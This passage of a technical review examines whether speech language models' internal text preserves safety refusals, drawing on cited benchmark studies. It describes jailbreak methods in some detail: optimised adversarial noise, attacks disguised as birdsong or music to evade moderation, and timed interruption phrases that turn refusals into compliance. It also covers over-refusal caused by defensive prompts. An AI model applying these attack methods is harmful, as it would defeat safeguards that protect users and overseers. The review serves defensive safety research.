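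Such a route can be harmless and even useful, for example by letting an assistant answer an upset caller in a gentler voice. A test of Moshi gives weak evidence that the route exists. Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a synthetic partner, then used a speaker-recognition model to check whose voice each stretch of Moshi's speech resembled. In 1.3 per cent of the stretches, the voice was closer to the partner's than to Moshi's own. Some of these may be mistakes by the recognition model, and a change of voice is very different from a change of words, but a transcript of Moshi's replies would show neither.

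SpeechGPT's chain of modality puts all the text before any of the speech. GLM-4-Voice starts speaking sooner because a single network alternates blocks of text tokens with blocks of audio tokens. *TurnGuide* (2025) describes a version with larger blocks, in which the model writes the text of a whole conversational turn before speaking it. A longer block puts the text further ahead of the speech, but it also delays the start of the speech, because the model has to write the block first. At 3.5 text tokens per second, a block of 14 tokens takes 4 seconds to say. As in SpeechGPT, the user's audio stays in the sequence while the network generates the speech.

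For comparison, *TurnGuide* also trained GLM-4-Voice on the same telephone conversations using Moshi's arrangement, which places each text token at the moment its word is spoken. One base model can therefore learn either arrangement. How far the text runs ahead of the speech depends heavily on how developers lay out the training data, so they could make the text come earlier for safety without designing a new kind of network.

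Mini-Omni generates text and speech in parallel. Arora and colleagues describe both it and the original LLaMA-Omni as having separate output channels for text and speech, with the speech tokens slightly delayed. When a network predicts a text token and a speech token in the same step, the speech token can't depend on the text token just chosen. The delay lets each speech token depend on text from earlier steps instead. Moshi samples the text token first within each frame, so the speech in that frame can depend on it.

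Another group of models pairs a language model that writes text with a separate speech generator. This arrangement resembles the second half of a cascade, except that the speech generator usually receives more than the text. *D2* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. In Qwen3-Omni, a part called the Thinker writes the text and another called the Talker produces the speech. The Talker receives the text and the Thinker's hidden states, which are the internal numbers the Thinker computes in choosing each word. LLaMA-Omni 2 also gives its speech generator the text and the language model's hidden states.

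Hidden states can help a voice sound natural because they may carry tone and context that the words leave out. But like Moshi's context vector, they can retain traces of the user's audio, so two recordings that lead to the same written refusal can still give the speech generator different inputs. A developer who wanted to guarantee that the speech depends only on the text, as in a cascade, would have to drop the hidden states, which would probably make the voice less expressive.

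### Full-duplex models after Moshi

Moshi is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Several newer models are also full-duplex, but each handles text in its own way.

*PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) starts from Moshi's trained weights, keeps its architecture, and adds a two-part prompt before the conversation begins. One part is a short voice sample on the channel for the model's own audio, which sets the voice the model speaks in. The other is a written description of a role, such as an agent for a health insurer, which the operator forces onto the model's text channel while its audio stays silent.

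The role description makes PersonaPlex much better at following instructions. On customer-service questions, GPT-4o rated its answers 4.48 out of 5 on average, against 1.75 for Moshi's. The description also adds words to the text channel that the model never says, so a monitor has to separate the prompt from the text that follows it. An operator could write safety rules into the prompt, but Roy and colleagues tested how well the model keeps to a role, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

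The voice sample shows that audio can shape the speech without passing through the text. On a scale where 1 means an identical voice, the similarity between the sample and the model's speech was 0.57 for PersonaPlex and 0.10 for Moshi. This influence is deliberate and comes from the operator's recording, but the user's audio enters the same Temporal Transformer.

PersonaPlex also shows that the coupling between text and speech is, on its own, a poor predictor of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Chang and colleagues gave Moshi and PersonaPlex 200 of VoiceBench's harmful requests, and Moshi scored 47.5 per cent for safety while PersonaPlex scored 5.0 per cent. The two models generate text and speech in the same way, so the difference must come mainly from training.

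Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *FLM-Audio* that Moshi's padding breaks sentences into fragments and so weakens the underlying language model. Their model writes each sentence without gaps, then fills its text stream with waiting tokens until the speech catches up. The speech starts two frames after the text, so the user waits no longer than with Moshi.

The text's lead over the speech is only 160 milliseconds at the first word, but it grows quickly. The model writes a 20-token sentence in 20 frames, or 1.6 seconds. Saying it at 3.5 tokens per second takes nearly 6 seconds, so the last word is written about 4 seconds before the user hears it. A monitor would thus have plenty of time to catch a harmful instruction at the end of a long sentence but almost none to catch a one-word answer.

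Writing whole sentences seems to help the model too. In a small comparison on 5 per cent of the training data, the whole-sentence version scored 61.6 per cent on a common-sense test, and a version with Moshi-style alignment scored 58.3. The drawback for safety is that the text and the voice are usually at different words. FLM-Audio's Depth Transformer doesn't receive the current text token. It works only from the main network's hidden state, which has to track the positions of both the voice and the text. Some of the text may also go unspoken, because the model learns to stop both streams when a user interrupts.

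FLM-Audio transcribes spoken requests during part of its training, but not in use. In an intermediate stage, Yao and colleagues trained the model to transcribe each spoken instruction before answering it. In the final stage, they removed the transcripts and trained it to answer directly from the audio. When they skipped the intermediate stage, the quality of its answers fell from 6.58 to 4.59 out of 10. Practice at transcribing therefore improved the model's handling of spoken instructions even after the transcripts were removed, much as it did in SpeechGuard. This practice may help with refusals, but a monitor still has no text of the request to check when the model is in use.

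Fang, Guo and Feng (2026), in *BayLing-Duplex*, use one language model for the whole conversation, with no separate module to decide whose turn it is. Fukuda, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *M3-DuplexBench*, describe the system as modelling the user's speech, its own text and its own speech together, so, like Moshi, it has text only for its own side. Chang and colleagues report that it was developed from GLM-4-Voice and works in chunks of 800 milliseconds, ten times as long as Moshi's frames. In their tests it took 5.57 seconds to begin a reply, compared with 0.615 seconds for Moshi. Part of that delay comes from its audio encoder, which processes audio in blocks of up to 4 seconds, so a monitor would have less than the full delay to check the text.

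Chang and colleagues' method converts turn-based models to full-duplex use, with chunks as short as 80 milliseconds. Their version of Qwen3-Omni keeps the Thinker and Talker and also feeds the model's own recent speech back in as audio. It scored 70.1 overall on VoiceBench, compared with 86.8 for the original Qwen3-Omni and 30.0 for Moshi. The more capable full-duplex models may therefore come to rely on hidden states as well as text.

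The table sets out the text each system generates in use, its timing, and the other things that can affect the voice.

| System | Text it writes | When the text comes | What else can influence the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Request and reply | Before the speech | Only the synthesiser's own settings |
| SpeechGPT | Request and reply | All of it before the speech | The user's audio tokens |
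| GLM-4-Voice | Reply | In blocks that alternate with speech | The user's audio and the model's earlier speech |
| TurnGuide | Reply | One turn at a time, before that turn's speech | The user's audio and the model's earlier speech |
| Mini-Omni | Reply | In parallel, slightly ahead of the speech | Internal states that also reflect the user's audio |
| LLaMA-Omni 2, Qwen3-Omni | Reply | Ahead of the speech, as a stream | The language model's hidden states |
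| Moshi | Reply | In the frame where each word starts | The context vector, which reflects both voices |
| PersonaPlex | Reply, after a role prompt from the operator | In the frame where each word starts | The context vector and a voice sample |
| FLM-Audio | Reply | A sentence at a time, starting two frames ahead | The hidden state, which reflects both voices |
| BayLing-Duplex | Reply | Alongside the speech, in 800-millisecond chunks | The user's audio and the model's earlier speech |

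## Whether internal text brings text-trained refusals back

Premise 2 is that refusals learned from text act on the text that a speech model writes. Plain harmful requests, spoken normally, are the fairest test of this. If a model doesn't refuse those, there is little point in testing its refusals against attacks.

A spoken request can benefit from text-trained refusals only under three conditions:

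- The text model that the developers started from already refused harmful requests.
- Teaching it to handle speech left those refusals in place.
- Spoken requests trigger them.

Three refusal rates help to show which condition has failed. Let R_backbone be the share of harmful typed requests that the original text model refuses. Let R_typed and R_spoken be the shares that the finished speech model refuses when people type the requests and when they speak them. Then

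R_spoken = R_backbone − (R_backbone − R_typed) − (R_typed − R_spoken)

The first bracket is the loss from speech training, and the second is the loss from asking aloud. Internal text could plausibly shrink the second loss because it turns the request or the reply into text. It can do little to restore refusals that speech training has erased, so there is little to recover if R_backbone is close to zero.

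### Moshi's refusals came from its speech training

Moshi is an awkward test of premise 2 because its text backbone, Helium, probably had few refusals to pass on. Défossez and colleagues trained Helium on 2.1 trillion tokens of public English text and describe no refusal training for it. Moshi learned to refuse only in the last stage of its speech training, from conversations with a text stream as well as a voice. The text stream may well have helped Moshi learn those refusals, but Moshi did not inherit them from a text model.

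Moshi had a middling score of 83.05 on ALERT, a benchmark of harmful prompts where higher scores mean safer answers. In the same 2024 table, GPT-4 scored 99.18, Llama 2 99.98 and Mistral 75.45. Défossez and colleagues evaluated only Moshi's text.

Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, transcribed and scored the spoken answers of two versions of Moshi with different voices. The two versions got 80.0 and 78.2 on ALERT, a little below 83.05, but a different judge or a different version of the model could explain a gap that small.

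The two versions did worse on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. They got 61.8 and 54.1 per cent right, while a model that complied with every request would get about half right. In one of the study's examples, a user asks for the best way to break into a house and says they want to steal something, and Moshi offers tips. The words alone make that request harmful, so Moshi could have refused it without picking up anything from the tone of voice.

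### Adding refusals through the text stream

Wu and colleagues then tried to improve Moshi's answers. They collected live conversations with the model, transcribed what the users said and discarded their audio. A text model, Mistral Large 2, flagged poor replies and wrote better ones, and the team used synthetic voices to turn the results back into speech. This gave Moshi another possible source of text-trained refusals, since Mistral could write refusals into the training data even though Helium had none.

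The training was a form of preference tuning, and its loss for each pair of replies was

loss = −log σ( (β/n_w) · log[π(T_w)/π₀(T_w)] − (β/n_l) · log[π(T_l)/π₀(T_l)] )

T_w and T_l are the texts of the preferred and rejected replies, and n_w and n_l are the lengths of those replies. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training moves the model from the original. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The text probabilities depend on both speakers' audio, but the loss doesn't include probabilities for the audio tokens.

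Training on the final mix of 93,490 pairs raised the first version's ALERT score from 80.0 to 85.3 and its XSTest score from 61.8 to 70.4, again measured on transcripts of the speech. When Wu and colleagues also applied the preference loss to the audio tokens, ALERT reached only about 81 and XSTest fell to about 58. Training the text probabilities alone was therefore enough to change what the voice said, and it worked better than training both text and audio. This is fairly good evidence that the reply text governs many of Moshi's spoken refusals.

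The improvement came from an unexpected part of the training data, though. One subset of 72,223 pairs dealt only with cases where Moshi had stayed silent when it should have answered, and training on it raised ALERT to 84.5 and XSTest to 69.8. In another subset, the 30,045 pairs differed only in the content of the reply, where one would expect lessons about safety to be, but training on it left ALERT at 79.9 and lowered XSTest to 55.4.

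One explanation is that Moshi's replies became longer, growing from 20.8 to 88.5 words on average. The judge, a classifier that labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance, might not count silence or half a sentence as a refusal. Another explanation is that Mistral wrote many of the answers that Moshi had failed to give, and some of them were refusals. The two explanations have different implications for premise 2. If the first is right, Moshi already tended to refuse and only needed to finish its sentences, but if the second is right, it learned new refusals from a text model.

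### Models that start from a text model with refusals

LLaMA-Omni is a much cleaner test because its language model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests reliably before speech training. In VoiceBench, the cascade built on the same language model refused nearly every spoken request, which is a fair stand-in for R_backbone. LLaMA-Omni also refused nearly every typed request, so speech training didn't measurably weaken its refusals in text, but it refused few spoken requests, a drop of 87 points. Even allowing for confused answers, the reply text clearly didn't restore the refusals.

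Some developers freeze the text model, leaving its weights unchanged while they train the parts that handle speech. Fukuda and colleagues describe Freeze-Omni this way, with streaming speech encoders and decoders around a frozen language model. Freezing guarantees that the language model refuses typed requests as it did before. It doesn't guarantee that speech triggers those refusals, because the speech encoder may produce inputs unlike typed words. LLaMA-Omni kept its typed refusals even without freezing.

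RedVox, a recent multilingual benchmark, gives a better idea of how audio interferes. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, built it from harmful requests that volunteers recorded in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. In the spoken version, a person reads out the harmful part, such as a wish to set up an illegal gambling parlour, and a typed line asks for advice. In a second version, the whole request is typed and accompanied by six seconds of silence or background noise. A third version has the typed request with no audio. A judge model labelled the answers of eight speech models.

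The open models generally gave harmful or borderline answers least often to text alone, more often to text with irrelevant audio, and most often to speech. Adding audio without speech to the same typed request raised Voxtral's share of such answers by up to 20 percentage points. Qwen3-Omni was the exception, since only one kind of added audio raised its share.

These tests suggest that request text may not be enough to restore refusals while the audio remains in context, even if the transcript is perfect and nobody has tampered with the audio. The model had the whole request in typed form, which is better than any transcript it could have written itself, and irrelevant audio still weakened its refusals. A model that transcribes its user and keeps the audio in context is in much the same position.

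The size of the effect needs some caution. About 31 per cent of the entries are stereotypes rather than dangerous requests, and the borderline answers include agreeing that Germans are hard-working and punctual. The comparison with the spoken version is also less clean than the one with silence and noise, because it splits the request between voice and typing.

### Other languages and missing documentation

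The RedVox results also vary by language. The eight models gave unsafe answers to 5.1 per cent of English requests and 10.0 per cent of those in the other four languages. Voxtral's rate was 14 per cent in English and 28 per cent in both Spanish and French. Savoldi and colleagues suspect that developers have too little material for safety training in languages other than English. If so, the text backbone may already refuse less often in Spanish, for example, and even a perfect transcript of a Spanish request would not close that part of the gap.

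OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 was the safest model overall, but 9.9 per cent of its answers were harmless only because it misunderstood the request. SpeechGPT also seems to have misunderstood requests.

Outsiders can't easily find out what refusals there were to preserve in most open speech models. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 38 speech models. Only 11 documented a safety evaluation, and only three of those evaluations covered languages other than English. Developers reported safety alignment, which could be any of data filtering, safety training or guardrails, for only 4 of the 34 open models, and LLaMA-Omni 2 was not one of the four.

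Documentation is a poor guide to behaviour in any case. Phi-4-Multimodal, one of the four models with documented safety training, gave unsafe answers to 16 per cent of the requests, while Qwen3-Omni, which isn't one of the four, did so for only 3.4 per cent, close to the proprietary models. Perhaps Qwen3-Omni inherited its refusals from the text model inside it, as premise 2 would predict. But it may instead have had safety training that its developers didn't document, and one can't tell which without published refusal rates for that text model and for Qwen3-Omni with typed input.

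### Plain requests to full-duplex models

Internal text would matter most for voice assistants that people interrupt and talk over. In *Duplex Jail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) tested four full-duplex models that write reply text. They mainly studied an attack that interrupts the model, but first measured how the models respond without interruptions. They used a synthetic voice to read out 520 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. They then transcribed each spoken answer and used a classifier to label it as harmful or not.

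The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over three runs.

| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench | Instructed to refuse harmful requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 6.5 | 11.0 | Yes |
| PersonaPlex-RL | 9.4 | 14.7 | Yes |
| FLM-Audio | 19.3 | 6.5 | No |
| BayLing-Duplex | 41.2 | 31.3 | No |

These results don't establish that Moshi's frame-by-frame text is a better safeguard than BayLing-Duplex's 800-millisecond chunks. Only the two PersonaPlex models had a system prompt telling them to refuse anything harmful, dangerous, illegal or unethical, because FLM-Audio's released interface doesn't accept system prompts and the prompt made BayLing-Duplex fail to generate properly. The four models also differ in their backbones and training data, and their ranking changed between benchmarks, with FLM-Audio third best on AdvBench and best on HarmBench.

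The prompt may well have made a large difference. PersonaPlex scored only 5.0 per cent for safety when Chang and colleagues tested it. With the prompt in Roh and colleagues' tests, the model evidently wrote refusals most of the time. They searched its reply text for fixed refusal phrases, such as "I can't", to decide when to interrupt, and found one in about 84 per cent of AdvBench trials. Different scoring could explain part of the contrast with the table, because a rambling answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

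PersonaPlex receives its written prompt through its own text channel. If the prompt explains the difference, then text in that channel can cause spoken refusals. That would support part of premise 2, although an operator wrote the text rather than the model. The evidence is indirect because it compares two studies with different requests and scoring. An easy check would be to run PersonaPlex on the same requests with and without the prompt.

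The refusal phrases also help to explain FLM-Audio's good result on HarmBench. Its reply text contained a refusal phrase in 38 per cent of those trials, and 6.5 per cent of its answers were harmful without an interruption. So at least 55 per cent of its answers were probably neither stock refusals nor harmful. Some may be refusals in other words, and others may be vague or off topic. For PersonaPlex on HarmBench, the same calculation gives at least 30 per cent. Attack success rates are therefore a weak measure of whether text-trained refusals have survived, because a model can also have a low rate if it fails to follow the question.

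### Refusals lost in conversational training

The fairest comparison in the table is between PersonaPlex and PersonaPlex-RL, which have the same architecture and had the same prompt. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues made PersonaPlex-RL by training PersonaPlex further (*Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, 2026). They wanted full-duplex models to get better at waiting through a pause, answering promptly, saying "I see" at the right moment and coping with interruptions.

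The method is reinforcement learning. The model hears a short clip of a real conversation and generates several continuations. A reward function scores each one, mostly on timing, and training makes the continuations that beat the average for that clip more likely. A text model also scores some of the answers for relevance and naturalness. No part of the reward concerns safety. As in the Moshi preference training, the loss uses only the probabilities of the text tokens, because these largely control both what the model says and when it speaks.

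Ohashi and colleagues trained Moshi and PersonaPlex on two sets of recordings. Fisher contains telephone calls between randomly paired people, and Seamless Interaction contains improvised scenes by actors and natural conversations between ordinary participants. The trained models then held live conversations with an automated partner, and a judge model scored how they handled safety tasks (higher is better).

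| Training | Moshi | PersonaPlex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| Fisher | 2.82 | 3.00 |
| Seamless Interaction | 3.44 | 3.28 |

PersonaPlex became less safe after training on the Fisher telephone calls. It didn't get worse in general, since its score for handling corrections rose from 3.08 to 3.50 and its score for keeping track of details rose from 3.20 to 3.70. Ohashi and colleagues suggest that the casual, cooperative style of the calls may have overwritten the model's tendency to refuse. That seems plausible, since strangers making small talk seldom have reason to refuse anything. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Moshi's safety score rose slightly after the same training.

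The order of training may matter too. Défossez and colleagues also trained Moshi on Fisher, but before they taught it to refuse. PersonaPlex starts from the finished Moshi, so its later training could weaken refusals that Moshi already had. Roy and colleagues trained it on 1,840 hours of synthetic customer-service conversations and 410 hours of questions and answers, and the released version adds 1,217 hours of Fisher calls. They describe no refusal training. This could be why Chang and colleagues found PersonaPlex so much less safe than Moshi, but nobody has tested the model after each step.

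Training on Seamless Interaction hardly changed PersonaPlex's score in the table above. But in tests by Roh and colleagues, the model trained on it, PersonaPlex-RL, gave harmful answers somewhat more often than the original. The rate rose by 2.9 points on AdvBench, which is unlikely to be chance variation because rates there differed by well under a point between runs. The 3.7-point rise on HarmBench is less certain because the results there varied more. It seems that a model's average safety score in conversation can stay level while it answers a few more plain harmful requests.

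PersonaPlex generated its reply text throughout, but this didn't prevent the loss on Fisher. The training acted on the text probabilities, so it weakened refusals through the same text stream that is supposed to carry them into speech. Wu and colleagues had also used that stream, but to strengthen refusals. Ohashi and colleagues recommend adding safety rewards or constraints to this kind of training, and their own results support that recommendation.

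### An experiment to isolate the effect

None of these studies compares the same model with and without internal text on harmful spoken requests. The test of Moshi without its inner monologue covered general-knowledge questions. Wu and colleagues varied which tokens they trained, but their model always generated text. LLaMA-Omni also generated text whether people typed or spoke to it.

A good experiment would train four speech models with the same architecture on the same recordings. Two would start from a text model that refuses harmful requests, and two from a version of that model without refusal training. In each pair, one model would generate reply text as well as audio, and the other only audio. The speech training data would need to contain no examples of refusals, because the models could otherwise learn to refuse from it, as Moshi did.

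Let r(b, m) be the share of harmful spoken requests that a model refuses aloud. Here b is 1 if its backbone had refusal training and 0 if not, and m is 1 if the model writes text and 0 if not. The effect of text on inherited refusals is

E = [r(1, 1) − r(1, 0)] − [r(0, 1) − r(0, 0)]

E subtracts the second bracket because text could raise the refusal rate simply by helping the model follow the question. In an invented example, text raises refusals from 50 to 80 per cent with the refusing backbone and from 5 to 15 per cent with the other, so E is 30 minus 10, or 20 points. The remaining 10 points of the rise would have happened even if the backbone had no text-trained refusals to recover.

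The scoring has to use the audio, because two of the models would produce no text and the others could speak an answer that differs from their text. Judges should sort the answers into refusals, harmful answers and everything else, so that they don't count a confused reply as a safe one. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch a model that has started refusing everything. If the models can take typed input, typed versions of the requests would show whether speech training had already erased the refusals. Adding a pair of models that also transcribe the user's speech would separate the effect of writing out the request from that of writing out the reply.

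Doing this in full would take a lot of compute. Fine-tuning Moshi into PersonaPlex took six hours on eight graphics processors, but Moshi had learned to speak with a text stream from its first stage of audio training, on millions of hours of recordings. A fair comparison has to go back to that stage, perhaps with much smaller models. Hiding the text tokens of the finished Moshi would take far less compute, but it would probably damage the model's speech so much that a missing refusal would mean very little.

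## Attacks that change the text and the speech together

An attacker can make a speech model say something harmful by getting it to write a harmful reply, because the speech normally follows the text. This is simpler than making the speech differ from the text. For the request about the neighbour's email, the reply text would open with "Sure", and the user would hear the same word. In such a case, premise 3 holds but premise 2 fails.

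With x for the user's audio, a for the reply text and u for the speech, as before, the probability of a particular reply is

p(a, u | x) = p(a | x) · p(u | x, a)

The attacker only has to raise the first factor for some harmful text a. The second factor favours speech that matches the text, so a model whose speech closely follows its text will speak a harmful reply as faithfully as a refusal. Researchers have raised the first factor mainly by adding engineered noise to the request and by interrupting the model while it replies.

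### Noise aimed at the reply

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, attacked Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni with noise that they computed separately for each recording. They assumed an attacker with full access to the model's weights. The attacker chooses a compliant opening for the reply, a*, and searches for a small change δ to the recording that makes this opening as likely as possible:

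maximise log p(a* | x + δ), with δ kept below a set size

The attacker uses the model's weights to work out which way to nudge each point of the recording, and repeats this many times. Once a model has written the opening of a compliant answer, it often writes the rest.

The test used 246 harmful requests in eight categories, read by three synthetic voices. Without noise, the attack success rate was 0 per cent for both models. With the engineered noise, it was 79.47 per cent for Qwen2-Audio and 91.69 per cent for LLaMA-Omni. Random noise left both rates at zero. The rate was also zero when the text models inside the two systems received the requests in writing. The text models could evidently refuse the requests, and the engineered noise kept the speech models from using that ability.

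The scoring makes the contrast look sharper than it is. Djanibekov and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the written reply was affirmative. A confused answer to a plain request would count as a failure, which may explain why LLaMA-Omni scored zero here even though VoiceBench found that it rarely refused spoken requests. Some successes were fairly harmless. When asked for a book promoting illegal drugs, Qwen2-Audio gave a cheerful reply agreeing to the request and then summarised *The Great Gatsby*. In other cases, the models complied and then added a refusal.

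Both figures measure only text, because Qwen2-Audio produces no speech and LLaMA-Omni was scored on its written replies. LLaMA-Omni generates its speech from that text, so its speech would probably comply too, but the experiment didn't measure this.

### Why writing a reply does not clean the audio

Noise can get past a cascade's transcript only as wrong words, and those words would have to talk the language model into complying. Reply text comes too late to filter the audio like this. By the time an end-to-end model writes its first word, the noise has already affected the internal states from which it chooses that word. The text is a product of the attack, and turning a corrupted state into words doesn't remove the corruption. (Request text has a similar weakness if the model still has access to the audio.)

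Djanibekov and colleagues also ran their attacked recordings through Whisper. The word error rate was between 6.0 and 16.7 per cent, depending on the category, and sensitive words were disproportionately affected. In one transcript, "bomb" became "van". A cascade would probably have responded more safely than the end-to-end models did. Given that transcript, it would probably have explained how to build a van. With a correct transcript, its language model would have received an ordinary harmful request and probably refused it.

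But the same transcript would mislead a monitor that relied on a separate recogniser running alongside an end-to-end model. The monitor would receive a question about a van and let it through, while the model answered the original request.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, give another example of a transcript filtering out an attack. They used a synthetic voice to read out prompts from five methods for jailbreaking text models. One method, which adds strings of symbols and invented words that mean nothing to a person, failed against a cascade because the synthetic voice couldn't pronounce the symbols and the recogniser didn't pass on the invented words. The methods that rely on meaningful wording worked against the cascade. The spoken prompts had an average success rate of 9.1 per cent against end-to-end models, compared with 42.7 per cent for text models. Chen and colleagues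 attribute this largely to length, since the prompts were often too long for the models' audio inputs. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence that the models detected harmful content.

### Recordings with no harmful request in them

The *AUDIOJAILBREAK* attack also optimises sound against a model's weights, but Chen and colleagues wanted to hide its purpose from people and moderation software. In one version, they sped up the harmful request until it was hard to follow. In others, the recording contained only a harmless question, a sound such as birdsong, or music, and the optimisation made the model start answering a harmful request that nobody had spoken.

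To check the disguise, they transcribed the recordings with Whisper and gave the transcripts to OpenAI's moderation system, which rates harmful content from 0 to 1. Undisguised attacks scored above 0.7, while disguised ones scored close to 0. Human listeners also judged 90 per cent of the recordings based on sounds or music to contain no instruction. Premise 1 fails completely on the user's side here, because even a perfect transcript of birdsong contains no request.

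The written answers were still harmful. Against LLaMA-Omni, the attack succeeded 46 to 64 per cent of the time, depending on the disguise. The rate in *SPIRIT* was much higher, at 91.69 per cent, perhaps because Chen and colleagues used a classifier that counts an answer as a success only if it contains harmful content, not just an agreeable opening. They also ran the answers through Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier for text, which flagged at least 94 per cent of the harmful ones. It also flagged at least half of the harmless ones, including replies that only repeated the request, although there were few harmless replies to test.

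These attacks work best on models whose weights are public. Noise computed on one model and played to another succeeded against LLaMA-Omni for 11 to 29 per cent of requests, even though a request counted as a success if just one of ten attempts worked. The success rate never exceeded 4 per cent against Qwen2-Audio, and the noise got no harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio.

A different attack did work on GPT-4o-Audio. The attacker plays a sound after another person has finished speaking, to make the model give a fixed, rude non-answer to an ordinary question. This worked at least once in ten attempts for 13 to 34 per cent of questions, depending on which model the researchers had used to compute the sound. The attack is more a nuisance than a source of dangerous instructions, but it shows that an attacker can take over a conversation by controlling only the end of the input.

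### Repairing the model's internal states

Djanibekov and colleagues also tested a defence that tries to remove the noise inside the model. They call it activation patching. It compares how strongly each neuron, one of the small computing units in the network, responds to a noisy recording and to a clean version of the same recording. With A(x_n) for a neuron's activation at step n of a recording L steps long, its sensitivity to the noise is

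ΔA = (1/L) · Σ |A(x_n + δ_n) − A(x_n)|, summed over n = 1 to L

The defence then replaces the noisy activations of the most sensitive neurons with the clean ones. In effect, it tries to remove noise from the internal states, as transcription does from a cascade's input.

In a test on Qwen2-Audio without a defence, only 20.5 per cent of attacked recordings failed to get a compliant answer. Patching the most sensitive 5 per cent of neurons in the language model raised this to 96.3 per cent, and patching 20 per cent raised it to 99.1 per cent. The quality score for answers to ordinary audio questions barely changed, from 6.77 out of 10 before patching to between 6.80 and 6.83 after. Running the audio through a noise-removal program instead stopped 99.2 per cent of attacked recordings from getting a compliant answer, but lowered the quality score to 6.28.

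Those safety and quality scores come from two slightly different defences. To measure safety, the researchers patched in activations from the original clean recording, which a real defender wouldn't have. To measure quality, they used a noise-removal program to approximate the clean recording, as a defender would. Patching in practice may therefore be less safe than 96 or 99 per cent. The attacker also didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did could look for noise that still works after noise removal and patching.

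Patching also takes more computation, which matters for a voice assistant that has to reply within a fraction of a second. Djanibekov and colleagues put it at three times the usual amount for each answer, plus the computation for noise removal. Patching also makes the model slightly worse at transcribing ordinary speech. Patching 5 per cent of the language model's neurons raised the word error rate on clear recordings from 2.64 to 3.15 per cent.

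Simpler ways of disrupting the noise have had mixed results. In *SPIRIT*, adding random noise to the attacked recordings stopped at least 95.9 per cent of the attacks, though answers became clearly worse. Chen and colleagues tried compression and added noise against their own attack, which still succeeded for more than 20 per cent of requests. Their attack allowed larger changes to the recording and ten attempts at each request, which may explain the difference.

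### A defensive prompt and its price

A much simpler defence is to tell the model, in its system prompt, to answer harmless spoken requests normally and refuse harmful ones. In a 2026 study of ten open models, Feng and colleagues found that such a prompt cut the average attack success rate from 24.5 to 6.4 per cent. Excluding plain harmful requests with no attack, which their average includes, the rate fell from 28.0 to 7.7 per cent.

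The prompt also raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1 to 46.1 per cent. That rate would be intolerable in most voice assistants, although everyday questions would probably be refused less often, since some of the harmless requests touched on sensitive subjects. The increase varied greatly between models. Voxtral Small's refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 51 per cent. MiDashengLM's rose only from 5 to 14 per cent, while its average attack success rate fell from 32.0 to 10.7 per cent. The prompt occasionally made an attack more successful. When an attacker hid the harmful request among harmless tasks, Voxtral Small complied 50 per cent of the time with the prompt and 39 per cent without it.

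Feng and colleagues compared the prompt with VoiceShield, a separate classifier that checks the user's audio before the model receives it. VoiceShield cut average attack success only to 16.5 per cent, but it led to fewer refusals of harmless requests than the prompt did, at 30.7 per cent. It reduced the success of jailbreaks that openly told the model to ignore its rules from 17.6 to 0.4 per cent, but did almost nothing against repeated attempts in different voices and languages, which still succeeded 44.1 per cent of the time.

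None of these attacks used noise optimised against the model, so the 6.4 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well a prompt would protect against *SPIRIT*'s method. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave Qwen2-Audio a prompt reminding it to respond responsibly. This reduced the success rate of their undisguised attack from 83.6 to 54.8 per cent. A text instruction evidently has some influence on the reply, but engineered sound can often outweigh it.

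### Interrupting a reply

Full-duplex models keep listening while they talk, so an attacker can influence a reply after it has begun, without engineered noise or access to the weights. To test this, Roh and colleagues gave their four models the 720 AdvBench and HarmBench requests again and played a short recorded phrase on the user's channel at different times.

The phrases don't mention the subject of the request, so the same recordings can be reused for any request. They adapt a text attack in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, but here the words arrive as the user's speech. Roh and colleagues screened candidate phrases on PersonaPlex with the AdvBench requests and kept three. Of the eight phrases they list, four made harmful answers more common and four made them rarer, so interrupting the model is not enough without the right wording.

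As in the tests without interruptions, they scored transcripts of the spoken answers over three runs. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers for the most effective phrase. Both PersonaPlex models again had the system prompt telling them to refuse.

| Model and requests | Phrase as the request ends | 0.5 seconds later | 1 second later | When a refusal appears in the text | After the reply ends |
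|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex, AdvBench | 29.3 | 38.2 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| PersonaPlex-RL, AdvBench | 39.9 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 48.6 | 37.9 |
| PersonaPlex, HarmBench | 19.5 | 25.7 | 20.5 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| PersonaPlex-RL, HarmBench | 30.2 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 30.2 | 28.3 |

On AdvBench, adding a phrase one second after the request raised the rate of harmful answers by 33.8 points for PersonaPlex and 39.3 points for PersonaPlex-RL. On HarmBench, the best fixed delay raised it by only 14.7 and 12.3 points. The HarmBench results probably better indicate how the attack would work on new requests, because the researchers chose the phrases for their success on AdvBench.

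An interruption could work by changing the text while the model is still generating it. Suppose PersonaPlex has written "I can't help with" when the attacker's phrase arrives. The phrase changes the context vector from which the model chooses its next text tokens, and the model doesn't have to finish its refusal. The text can switch to compliance, and the speech changes with it. An interruption couldn't change a SpeechGPT reply in this way, because SpeechGPT finishes writing its answer before it starts to speak.

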